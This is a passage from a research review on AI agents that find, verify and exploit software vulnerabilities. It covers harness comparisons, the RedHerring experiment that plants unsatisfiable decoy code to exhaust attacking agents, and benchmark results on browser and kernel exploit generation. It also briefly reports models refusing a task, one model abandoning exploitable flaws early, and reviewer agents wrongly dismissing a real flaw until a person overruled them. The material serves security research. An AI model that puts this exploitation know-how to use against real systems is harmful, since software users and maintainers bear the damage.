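| MiniSWE | 5 found | 5 found | 5 found |

OpenHands did better than Claude Code with two of the models and worse with GLM-5.2. The numbers are so small that one or two different answers would change the order in several places, but they do count against the idea that the harness that reads more sparingly will always do better.

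Lu and Chen found a larger gap. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three harnesses on the same ten tasks, once each. With OpenCode, it triggered a crash in all ten, for a total of $8.58. With Cybench and EnIGMA, it succeeded in five each, for $49.34 and $21.06. EnIGMA has its own command for searching within a file, so the ability to search was evidently not enough. Lu and Chen suspect that the weaker harnesses discarded useful parts of the agent's history when it grew too long, forcing the agent to repeat its analysis, but they did not test this separately.

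### Finding the code and recognizing the flaw

An agent can read the right lines of code and still miss the flaw. *ChainVul* (2026) measures how much of the code relevant to a vulnerability an agent reaches while exploring a repository. The figure was above 85% both when agents detected the flaw and when they missed it. The agents explored well whichever model they used. For flaws like these, searching better would help an agent less than better understanding the code it has already found.

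Shi and colleagues describe the same problem in their failed runs. Some agents found the vulnerable region but could not trace the full path from the input to the error. Others lacked specialized knowledge, such as cryptography or processor emulation. Agents that didn't understand the code sometimes tried arbitrary inputs instead.

Lu and Chen analyzed 200 runs of four agents, with and without various methods for saving money. Locating and understanding code used the most tokens, 43.1% of the total, while reasoning about a vulnerability and how to trigger it used another 17.3%. In the 67 failed runs, however, agents got stuck more often on reasoning than on locating and understanding code.

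The boundary between general reading and targeted search is uncertain because the two can look almost identical in a trajectory. Lu and Chen's first set of labels assigned 55.8% of tokens to locating and understanding code and only 4.8% to reasoning about flaws. A review by another model showed that the labeling rules had missed many cases where an agent read code to test a suspicion, and the researchers moved about 3,000 steps from the first category to the second. In a later check, people who had not seen the revised labels agreed with 94% of a random sample of them.

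Agents also fetched the same fragments of code repeatedly. One response is to give them a map of the project. Lu and Chen tested CodeGraph, which an agent can query to find which functions call or refer to each other. With Codex, it reduced the total cost of ten tasks from $21.43 to $15.62, but successes fell from eight to seven. With EnIGMA, successes fell from five to two and the cost rose from $21.06 to $58.22. Each task was run only once, so chance could account for some of these changes, but they are no evidence that a map helps every agent.

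Lu and Chen's own tool, AVRI, records how input moves forward from the entry point and which conditions would make a suspicious operation unsafe. It links the two when the code supports a connection, and marks the agent's guesses as guesses. On 20 tasks, it reduced costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without lowering their success rates. This suggests that some of the rereading happened because agents lost track of what they had already worked out.

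### Four patterns in how agents choose what to follow

An agent usually has more leads than it can investigate. Li and colleagues studied how agents handle this in 521 compiled programs from the firmware (built-in software) of Linux-based devices such as routers. They used an existing analysis tool to select programs likely to be vulnerable and had four models examine each one: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0. They then analyzed one session per program, 99,563 reasoning steps in total. The agents chose which leads to pursue without a separate search algorithm.

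Using rules that look for particular sequences of steps, they identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Sessions in which it appeared | Average number per session | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pruning | 83.5% | 6.4 | Throughout, with a slight peak just after the middle |
| Path-dependent lock-in | 97.6% | 18.5 | 24% in the first tenth of the session |
| Targeted backtracking | 93.8% | 1.9 | 47% in the last tenth |
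| Knowledge-guided prioritization | 97.6% | 27.0 | Fairly evenly |

In early pruning, the agent considers several leads and drops some of them. This makes a large program manageable, but the agents rarely returned to a discarded lead, even when they later found relevant information. In one session, the agent noted that three places in a program called a function it was investigating and planned to examine each one. It then found what looked like a buffer overflow, concentrated on that, and did not go back to the other calls. This is a sensible way to find one flaw quickly, but the agent could easily have missed a second one.

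Lock-in means that the agent commits to one path and keeps working on it. Tracing a value through several functions requires this persistence, because the agent would lose track of the value if it switched leads every few steps. Lock-in does harm when the path is wrong. Li and colleagues saw agents continue along a path after the evidence for it had weakened, without seriously considering the alternatives. Switches between lock-in and pruning made up 79.4% of all changes from one pattern to another.

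In targeted backtracking, the agent returns to a lead it noticed earlier and set aside. This can rescue a session that has reached a dead end, but it happened only about twice per session, often near the end, when the agent may have little of its budget left. The late timing is partly due to the definition, which counts a return only after a substantial interval, so backtracking could hardly occur early in a session.

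In knowledge-guided prioritization, the agent ranks leads using what it learned in training about dangerous functions and past vulnerabilities. For example, it puts a function that runs operating-system commands at the top of the list. This directs effort to places where flaws are common, but it could also draw the agent's attention away from an unusual flaw that resembles nothing in its training. Li and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. Ranking files from 1 to 5 carries a similar risk because it relies on the same kind of general knowledge.

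The study does not show which patterns lead to success. In 198 of the 521 sessions, the agent reported at least one vulnerability that fitted a standard category, but the researchers warn against using the frequency of a pattern to predict the result, because a complicated program may produce more pruning and backtracking by offering more leads. The researchers also favored complete and long sessions when they chose their sample, so the averages may be too high for ordinary runs.

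Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how much lock-in hurts performance. When an agent failed a task, they started a new run with an empty context, a summary of the failed attempt and feedback on what had gone wrong. The success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. New runs without the summary and feedback mostly failed again, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes.

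Assigning agents to different files works around the same problem without changing how each agent works. Each agent can still commit to a lead too early, but the agents are less likely to commit to the same one.

### BigSleep and Fuzzilli

All of these searches begin with an agent reading code, while a fuzzer starts from inputs. A comparison at Google indicates how much the two approaches overlap in the flaws they find.

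BigSleep is a vulnerability-finding agent that grew out of Naptime, an earlier Google project. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, announced the agent's first discovery in real software, a memory error in the database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they received the report. BigSleep now also examines V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Once a day, it reviews newly added code and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Reviewing recent changes also narrows the search, because they are a small part of the project and have been tested less than the rest.

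Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. It runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing new code within a few hours. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared the bugs that the two systems reported in V8 from April to September 2026.

| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

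The ranking depends on what is counted. BigSleep's lead in total reports means little, because many of its early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's larger number of reported vulnerabilities is also misleading. The system that files the reports recognizes duplicates by the sequence of function calls at the crash, and one flaw can produce slightly different sequences, so it can be reported more than once. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities with at least one associated fix, and excluded reports marked as duplicates or as intended behavior. By that measure, the two are roughly tied, 45 to 37.

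Groß gives two estimates of the share of flaws that both systems can find. The bug reports from the six months overlap by 25%. That figure is probably too low, since a bug that one system reports first may be gone before the other can find it. Based on separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated potential overlap is about 60%. Even the higher estimate leaves a substantial share that only one of the two approaches would find, and Groß recommends using both.

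The result comes from one unusually well-tested program and a fuzzer built specifically for that kind of target. The balance could be quite different in a project with little previous fuzzing. Groß does not calculate a cost per vulnerability, because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

Reading code can reveal flaws that fuzzing misses. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, while a normal frame has a handful. A fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos is unlikely to produce such a frame, but an agent reading the code can see a mismatch between a counter and the table that stores its values.

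Fuzzers do better than agents when a flaw depends on a combination of values that nobody would think to try. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes how the two can work together. Language models are good at building inputs with a complicated structure, such as a valid ZIP archive, and a fuzzer can then try millions of variations per second. Together they found seven vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark that neither the agents nor the fuzzer found alone.

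Reading can also uncover flaws that never cause a crash. A logic bug breaks a rule, possibly unwritten, about how the software should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

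## Verification: testing whether a suspected flaw is real

A flaw that an agent suspects in a particular line of code may not be real. A check in another file may block every dangerous input, or the agent may have misread the code. Testing a suspicion usually takes much longer than forming it, and the reliability of the result depends on the kind of flaw.

### Reaching the code and triggering the flaw

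In *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation*, Li, Che and colleagues (2026) require a proof-of-concept input to reach the suspect code and then cause the predicted error there. Many inputs reach the code without causing the error, because a function can run millions of times without harm and fail only for one combination of values.

If the agent finds a check in the code that makes the suspect line safe in every case, it can drop the suspicion without running anything. Otherwise it builds the program and runs it on an input written to trigger the flaw. A crash of the expected type in the expected place confirms the suspicion. If the program rejects the input early, the agent may have the file format wrong. If the program accepts the input and nothing happens, the agent has to reconsider what the flaw depends on. In Carlini and colleagues' searches,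 the agent could also add debugging code to the program or use a debugger before trying again.

A known flaw in GPAC, a program for handling video files, causes a crash only if a file is valid enough for GPAC to merge its fragments and then makes GPAC treat one kind of data object as another. An agent using OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to trigger the crash after 74 iterations, even with no spending limit. It alternated between files that GPAC rejected and valid files that never reached the faulty step. GPAC's ordinary output gave the agent little information about what to change.

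Li, Che and colleagues built DrillAgent, which gives the model more detailed feedback. It records which conditions in the code an input failed to meet and describes them in terms of the source code. DrillAgent triggered the GPAC flaw, and on a benchmark of real C and C++ flaws it solved up to 52.8% more tasks than the best competing agent. The researchers told DrillAgent where each flaw was, so the result applies only to verification, not to the search before it.

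### How much of a run goes to verification

In the 300 open-ended searches that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, verification took 73.8% of the running time, with a 95% confidence interval of 71.7% to 75.5%. Forming hypotheses took 7.3%, and other steps took the remaining 19% or so.

The agents also had more suspicions than they could test:

| | Total in 300 runs | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses formed | 9,551 | 32 |
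| Tests begun | 7,301 | 24 |
| Tests abandoned without a conclusion | 4,576 | 15 |
| Tests that reached a conclusion | 2,725 | 9 |

The agents abandoned 63% of the tests they began. Giving up without a conclusion does not show that the code is safe, so some of the abandoned hypotheses could have been real flaws, as could some of the 2,250 that the agents never tested.

Zhang and colleagues report that testing a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one. Their appendix repeats the ratio without a formula, and the published shares and counts do not reproduce it. Dividing the two shares of time, 73.8 by 7.3, gives 10.1. Taking into account that the agents tested fewer hypotheses than they formed gives a higher figure:

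(73.8 ÷ 7,301) ÷ (7.3 ÷ 9,551) ≈ 13.2

The researchers may have calculated a ratio for each run and then averaged the ratios, which could give a number different from both. Testing still took at least ten times the resources by all three figures. Those figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as verification. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, produced all 300 runs and labeled the steps. A stronger model might test suspected flaws faster or flag fewer false ones.

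### An experiment with decoys

If testing takes this much time, an agent's results should depend heavily on which suspicions it chooses to test. The time shares alone can't establish this, so Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with RedHerring, a tool they built that adds harmless but vulnerable-looking code to a project. If testing time is what limits the agents, they should find fewer real flaws when they spend time on these decoys.

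For a decoy *d*, let *C<sub>d</sub>* be the effort an agent spends testing it, with zero for an agent that never tests it. The expected effort is then:

E[*C<sub>d</sub>*] = Pr[agent tests *d*] × E[*C<sub>d</sub>* | agent tests *d*]

The expected effort an agent spends on a decoy is the chance that it tests the decoy multiplied by the average effort it spends once it starts. If an agent tests a decoy in half of its runs and spends 20 minutes on it each time, the decoy takes up 10 minutes per run on average. Five such decoys would take up an average of 50 minutes of a three-hour run.

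A decoy therefore has to be both attractive and slow to rule out, and these aims can conflict. A complicated condition in front of the dangerous code makes the decoy harder to rule out, but it can also make the code look unreachable, so the agent skips it.

RedHerring copies the general structure of a real past vulnerability, from the arrival of outside data to a dangerous operation. It then puts the operation behind a condition that no input can meet, and makes the condition resemble the project's ordinary input processing. One version uses the remainders of square numbers. For example, no whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21, the product of the primes 3 and 7, so code that runs only for such a number will never run. Anyone can confirm this by trying the numbers from 0 to 20. In place of 21, RedHerring uses the product of two secret primes, a number more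 than 600 digits long. A defender who knows the primes can quickly check that the condition is impossible. The best known method for anyone else is to work out the primes first, which is impractical for a number of that size.

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in Claude Code on 70 code snapshots from 33 open-source projects. Each model searched every snapshot once in its original form and once with five decoys added, using the same prompt and tools and a limit of three hours and 300 rounds. A flaw counted as found only if the agent supplied an input that crashed the program. The decoys could not cause a crash, so every counted flaw was in the original code.

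Every model found fewer real flaws when decoys were present, with drops ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents spent between 30.6% and 51.5% of their generated tokens on the decoys, and the drop was larger for models that spent more. Suspecting a decoy did not always help. In one search of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the agent explicitly suspected a decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash.

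The researchers also ran Qwen3.8-Flash with a notice that the code might contain decoys. The drop was then 37.2%, compared with 60.4% without the notice. The 37.2% is measured against an agent that received the notice while searching the original code. The notice reduced that agent's finds too, probably by making it too suspicious of real flaws.

More code means more to read, which could also slow an agent down. To separate this from the cost of testing, the researchers removed parts of the decoys:

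| Inserted code | Looks vulnerable | Hard to rule out | Drop in real finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoy | Yes | Yes | Largest |
| Difficult condition only | No | Yes | Smaller |
| Suspicious code behind a simple condition | Yes | No | Smaller |
| Harmless code behind a simple condition | No | No | Smallest |

The plainly harmless code used more of the agent's tokens than either partial decoy, but caused the smallest drop in the number of flaws it found. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent reading the code without forming a hypothesis that it then had to test. They did not test that explanation separately, but the result is evidence against the idea that extra reading alone caused the drops.

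The comparison is good evidence that the decoys caused the effect, because nothing else was meant to differ between the paired searches. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers ran each configuration only once and left out Claude and GPT models, which refused the task. The prompt also prohibited fuzzers, which would probably waste less effort on decoys because they don't form hypotheses. The decoys were much harder to rule out than most misleading code in ordinary projects, so an agent searching a normal codebase probably loses a smaller share of its finds to false leads.

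### What a sanitizer can confirm

The decoy experiment used a sanitizer to determine which finds were real. A server ran each submitted input in a fresh, isolated copy of the program and reported to the agent only whether the input had triggered an error and how many distinct crashes the agent had found so far. Timeouts and memory leaks did not count. After each search, a separate program reran all the saved inputs and counted the distinct crashes.

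This kind of check is very reliable for memory errors because the sanitizer detects the error directly, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent the Firefox project 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all were confirmed as real. They also had not yet encountered a false positive in several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg. These figures cover only findings that the sanitizer had confirmed, so they don't show how many of the agent's earlier suspicions were wrong.

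Mozilla got better results in its search for Firefox flaws after it had agents test their suspicions by running code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early attempts in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code, but produced too many false positives for this to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla later built a harness in which agents write and run test cases, so they can discard suspicions that they can't reproduce. Mozilla credits both the harness and better models for the improvement.

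A sanitizer report is strong evidence that a flaw exists, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because the agent may have chosen the wrong input. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which all the reviewing agents rejected a suspected overflow in the color-management library lcms2, on the grounds that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways the flaw could matter, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The flaw was real and now has a CVE number.

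The test must also match what a real attacker could do. When Mozilla's agents look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, the restricted environment that displays web pages, they may alter Firefox's own code, but the altered code must run only inside the sandbox. This is because the test assumes that an attacker has already taken control there. If the agents could also alter the more privileged part of the browser, a crash would not show that an attacker could escape.

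### Flaws that need judgment

A sanitizer can't confirm a logic bug, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. Carlini and colleagues found such bugs with Mythos Preview, including ways for outsiders to give themselves administrator rights. They say they don't have a check for logic bugs like the near-perfect one they have for memory errors.

To verify a suspected flaw, someone has to decide what the software is supposed to do. The documentation may not specify this, and behavior that looks wrong may be deliberate. Anthropic faced this problem when an agent found hundreds of potential bugs in Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas by testing general properties that the code should have. The company reviewed each bug before reporting it and describes the process as more laborious than its ordinary code reviews.

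Running the program can still help if someone designs a test for the particular flaw, but the test itself can be wrong. Agarwal describes a proof of concept for the cryptographic library wolfSSL that seemed to confirm a leak of secret information but was detecting a value that the test program had computed itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a proof of concept must measure the target's behavior, not its own.

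### Review by a second agent

Many harnesses have another agent review a finding before a person sees it. In Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview, a final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting. This was useful even for crashes that a sanitizer had confirmed, because the agent could filter out flaws that would affect almost nobody. In an earlier project, Anthropic had Claude remove duplicate crashes and prioritize the rest.

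A reviewer that reads a convincing report may repeat its mistakes. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report can bias a model acting as judge, and that invented details are hard to recognize without checking the code. The paper's system reconstructs the path from outside input to the dangerous operation, and runs a test where possible. If it can't settle a condition, it lists that condition as unresolved in the final report.

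Reviewers can also be too quick to call code safe. In early experiments with *OpenAnt*, a model that considered only one line of attack often missed flaws that another line of attack would have exposed. The system's second review therefore includes some code that the first stage classified as safe. The system accepts a flaw only if an attacker could use it to harm someone else, which rules out reports of users damaging only their own accounts.

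Agarwal's reviewers had explicit instructions to disprove each suspected flaw. Some saw only the claim, without the reasoning behind it, so that a persuasive argument would not influence them. Over 31 days, this process rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws, or 79%. In the two projects where Agarwal used the finished process from the start, it rejected 25 of 30.

In one failure of this process, more than 80 agents working on the cryptographic library OpenSSL endorsed a supposed flaw that would have let an attacker learn about encrypted data from differences in the library's responses. Ten agents assigned to check the flaw all agreed that it was real. Then an agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The flaw would have made the responses differ, but they were identical, so it did not exist. The earlier agents had all made the same wrong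 assumption about what happens when decryption appears to succeed.

Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence because they tend to make the same mistakes. Using a different model helps only to a degree. Agarwal cites a 2025 study by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, in which pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. In Agarwal's own project, reviewers from a different model family caught about five false findings that had passed every earlier stage. They also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that the first family had approved.

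Agarwal ran the project alone and did not compare it with a version without the reviewers. The rejection rate doesn't show how many real flaws the process discarded, and the agents would have discarded the lcms2 overflow if a person had not overruled them.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a more controlled test. In 20 runs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 attacked Juice Shop, a web shop that its developers deliberately made vulnerable for training. A second model reviewed the findings in ten of the runs.

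| Median per run | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rejected before the final report | 2 | 0 |
| Share of reported findings judged real | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| Share of a list of known flaws found | 25% | 20% |

The reviewer made the reports more accurate, but more than half of the findings in a typical report were still judged false. The difference in the number of known flaws found was small enough to be due to chance. In another 40 runs on two targets, Moutesidis separated the effect of the reviewing model from that of the fixed rules that decided which findings the system could report. The rules alone removed no false findings, so the benefit came from the model.

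The full system kept 93.8% of the findings judged real. Moutesidis had set a minimum of 90% in advance, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a true rate of 87.5%, so the system did not pass this test. A model from the same family judged which findings were real, and a planned check by people had not yet been done. The agents probed a running website, so the results may not carry over to an agent that searches source code.

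### Severity and the limits of human review

Once a flaw is confirmed, someone still has to decide how serious it is. According to Carlini and colleagues, human experts reviewed 198 reports from Mythos Preview and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%.

Results from a larger sample were less favorable. In an update on Project Glasswing, its program for using Mythos Preview to secure important software, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, found that 90.6% were real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% of all the findings as high or critical, so the model was much better at judging whether a flaw was real than whether it was serious. The reviewers lowered the rating of about three in ten of the real flaws to medium or below.

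Mozilla bases its severity ratings on the type of crash. If a sanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla generally rates the flaw as high and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. This saves the time needed to build an exploit and reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous flaw. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 received the high rating, which does not require a working exploit.

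Separating real flaws from false reports can take more human time than producing the reports. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the AI Security Institute searched a test copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, spending less than £1,000 on model usage. Having a coding agent read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports rated high or critical, but it was also the least accurate. Some reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already covered others. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports were real, so this method took the most human time overall.

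Anthropic's work on open-source software has the same bottleneck at a much larger scale. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities found by its models as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be real, including flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing.

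By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of these without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Skipping this review gets reports out faster but leaves more of the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

False reports have already overwhelmed some projects. Agarwal notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward program for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) compares bug reports with others from the same project and quarter. When the reporter had used AI as an aid, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report, mostly to check the claims and ask follow-up questions. When AI had discovered the bug, maintainers did less than usual to check the report or resolve it. Such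 reports tend to be more complete and need fewer basic questions, but the drop in checking and fixing suggests that maintainers also give them less attention.

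## Exploitation: from a confirmed flaw to a working attack

Confirming a flaw doesn't show what an attacker could do with it. An exploit has to make the program do something the attacker chose rather than just crash, usually despite defenses designed to prevent it.

Some real flaws may never become working exploits. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the intended memory, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart on a shared cloud server. An attacker could easily crash the server with it, but Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit.

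### How far agents get after a crash

Modern software has several layers of defense, and an attacker usually has to get past them one at a time, gaining a little more control at each step. Address space layout randomization puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of a program.

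*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this progress into 16 capabilities on five levels and checks each one automatically. Lee and Brumley gave agents 41 known flaws in V8, along with the developers' repairs, and left V8's normal defenses on. Each model had three attempts per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. The table counts the flaws for which at least one attempt reached a given point.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Gained access outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
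|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws without completing an exploit for any of them, though it completed one in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The turn limit doesn't seem to explain these failures, because the agents stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had some control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, but needed 110 to 200 turns to finish. Exploitation took only 15% of the steps in the capture-the-flag puzzles, but it can take most of a run against a well-defended program.

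### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic tested whether two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, could turn flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained partial control, meaning that it could set values in the processor's registers, which hold the data the processor is working on.

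Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the standard test as five trials for each of 50 crash categories, or 250 in total. If the 181 successes came from those trials, as seems likely, the success rate was about 72%.

Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out as the most promising even when instructed to start from a different crash. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across both versions of the test it used four different flaws to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

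Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two best flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had also recognized them as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly and found some it could exploit. Choosing the most exploitable flaw therefore only helps an agent that can exploit it.

The test also leaves out the sandbox around Firefox's web-page processes and some of the browser's other defenses. A success means the model took control of the JavaScript engine in a test environment. A web page would have to do more than that to take over someone's computer.

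Later models have nearly reached the maximum score. Anthropic reports these results in its system card for Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Working exploits in 250 trials | Trials with at least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98.0%) | At least 98.0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gained partial control almost equally often, but Opus 5 got no further in about 87 trials, compared with about four for Mythos 5. Nearly all of the difference between them was therefore in how often they got beyond partial control.

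### The severity ladder

In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that another model found. Anthropic's five-step severity ladder, which runs from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control (tier 5), covers both finding a flaw and exploiting it. The evaluators grade the worst crash the model produces.

Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects:

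| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1, at tier 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced roughly twice as many low-tier crashes as either older model, and it was the only one to reach the top tier, full control. It did so on only ten targets, about one in 700 of the entry points.

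A later version of the test separates finding flaws from exploiting them more clearly. It uses only about 830 entry points, all with known crashing inputs, so its success rates can't be compared directly with those from the larger set. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found a memory error in 79% to 80% of trials, but Anthropic reports that they reached the top tier 4, 13 and 17 times, respectively. The difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance, but the difference between 4 and 17 is less likely to be. Models that find flaws equally often can evidently differ in how well they exploit them.

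Tests that measure only how well a model finds flaws can miss large differences in how well it exploits them. The research group Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were hard to tell apart on older security benchmarks, partly because both scored close to the maximum. On newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

### What defenses prevent

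Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured how much standard defenses hinder agents in *ExploitGym*. They ran seven models on the benchmark's original 898 tasks with certain defenses off and a two-hour limit, then reran the tasks the models had solved with those defenses on.

| Model | Successes with defenses off | Successes when rerun with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
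| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| The other four models combined | 38 | 0 |

With the defenses on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of the tasks it had solved before, and GPT-5.5 on 18%. The defenses stopped most exploits, and they stopped the weaker models almost completely. Some of the drop may not be due to the defenses, because an agent that solves a task once might fail it on a second attempt under the same conditions. Rerunning the tasks with the defenses still off would have shown how often this happens.

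In one case, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only a harmless error message on the ordinary version. With the defenses off, the agent worked out that the underlying flaw was more serious than it looked and eventually ran code of its choice, which it could not do with the defenses on.

An agent also has to judge whether an exploit is possible. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unexploitable. It may sometimes have been right, since the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task and some flaws may be impossible to exploit.

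### Exploits for operating-system kernels

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the rest of the machine. Exploits for it are especially hard to build because other programs constantly change the kernel's memory, many flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task required a specific effect, such as revealing a hidden memory address or writing a given value to a given place, but not full control of the machine. An automatic check chose new targets for each run, so an agent couldn't succeed by causing a crash or copying an old answer.

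In the harder version, the agents received a description of the flaw and the developers' repair, but no proof of concept. On the 25 Linux tasks, they caused many more crashes than controlled effects:

| Model and harness | Tasks with a confirmed kernel error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 21 | 14 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17 | 3 |

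With a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20 Windows tasks, up from 1 without it, and 23 of the 25 Linux tasks. Jang and colleagues warn against concluding from the difference between the Linux and Windows results that Windows itself is harder to exploit, because the Windows tasks required a different effect, gave the agents no source code and used different tools.

In successful runs, the agent typically checked its progress along the way and rarely wrote a complete exploit in one step. It reached the faulty code, confirmed that it could trigger the flaw, learned what it needed to know about the kernel's state, and only then produced the required effect. The agent failed more often when the task gave little sign of progress before the end. The researchers saw this pattern in the trajectories but did not test whether making an agent check its progress would improve its results.

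The harness also made a difference. Jang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode with the same prompt, tools, tasks and limit on tool calls. With a proof of concept supplied, the results on Linux were:

| Required effect | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden kernel address | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Redirect what the kernel runs next | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Read a monitored piece of memory | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
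| Overwrite a monitored piece of memory | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All Linux tasks | 19 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012). But two-thirds of it comes from one kind of task, and OpenCode did slightly better on Windows, completing 6 of 20 tasks to Claude Code's 5. The researchers suggest that on Linux the harnesses differed in how well they used feedback from failed attempts to produce the specific result the check required.

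Each harness had only one run per task, and results can vary considerably between runs. In five repeats of the Linux tests, GPT-5.4 in Codex solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks each time, and it solved 21 of them at least once.

### An agent that needed an expert

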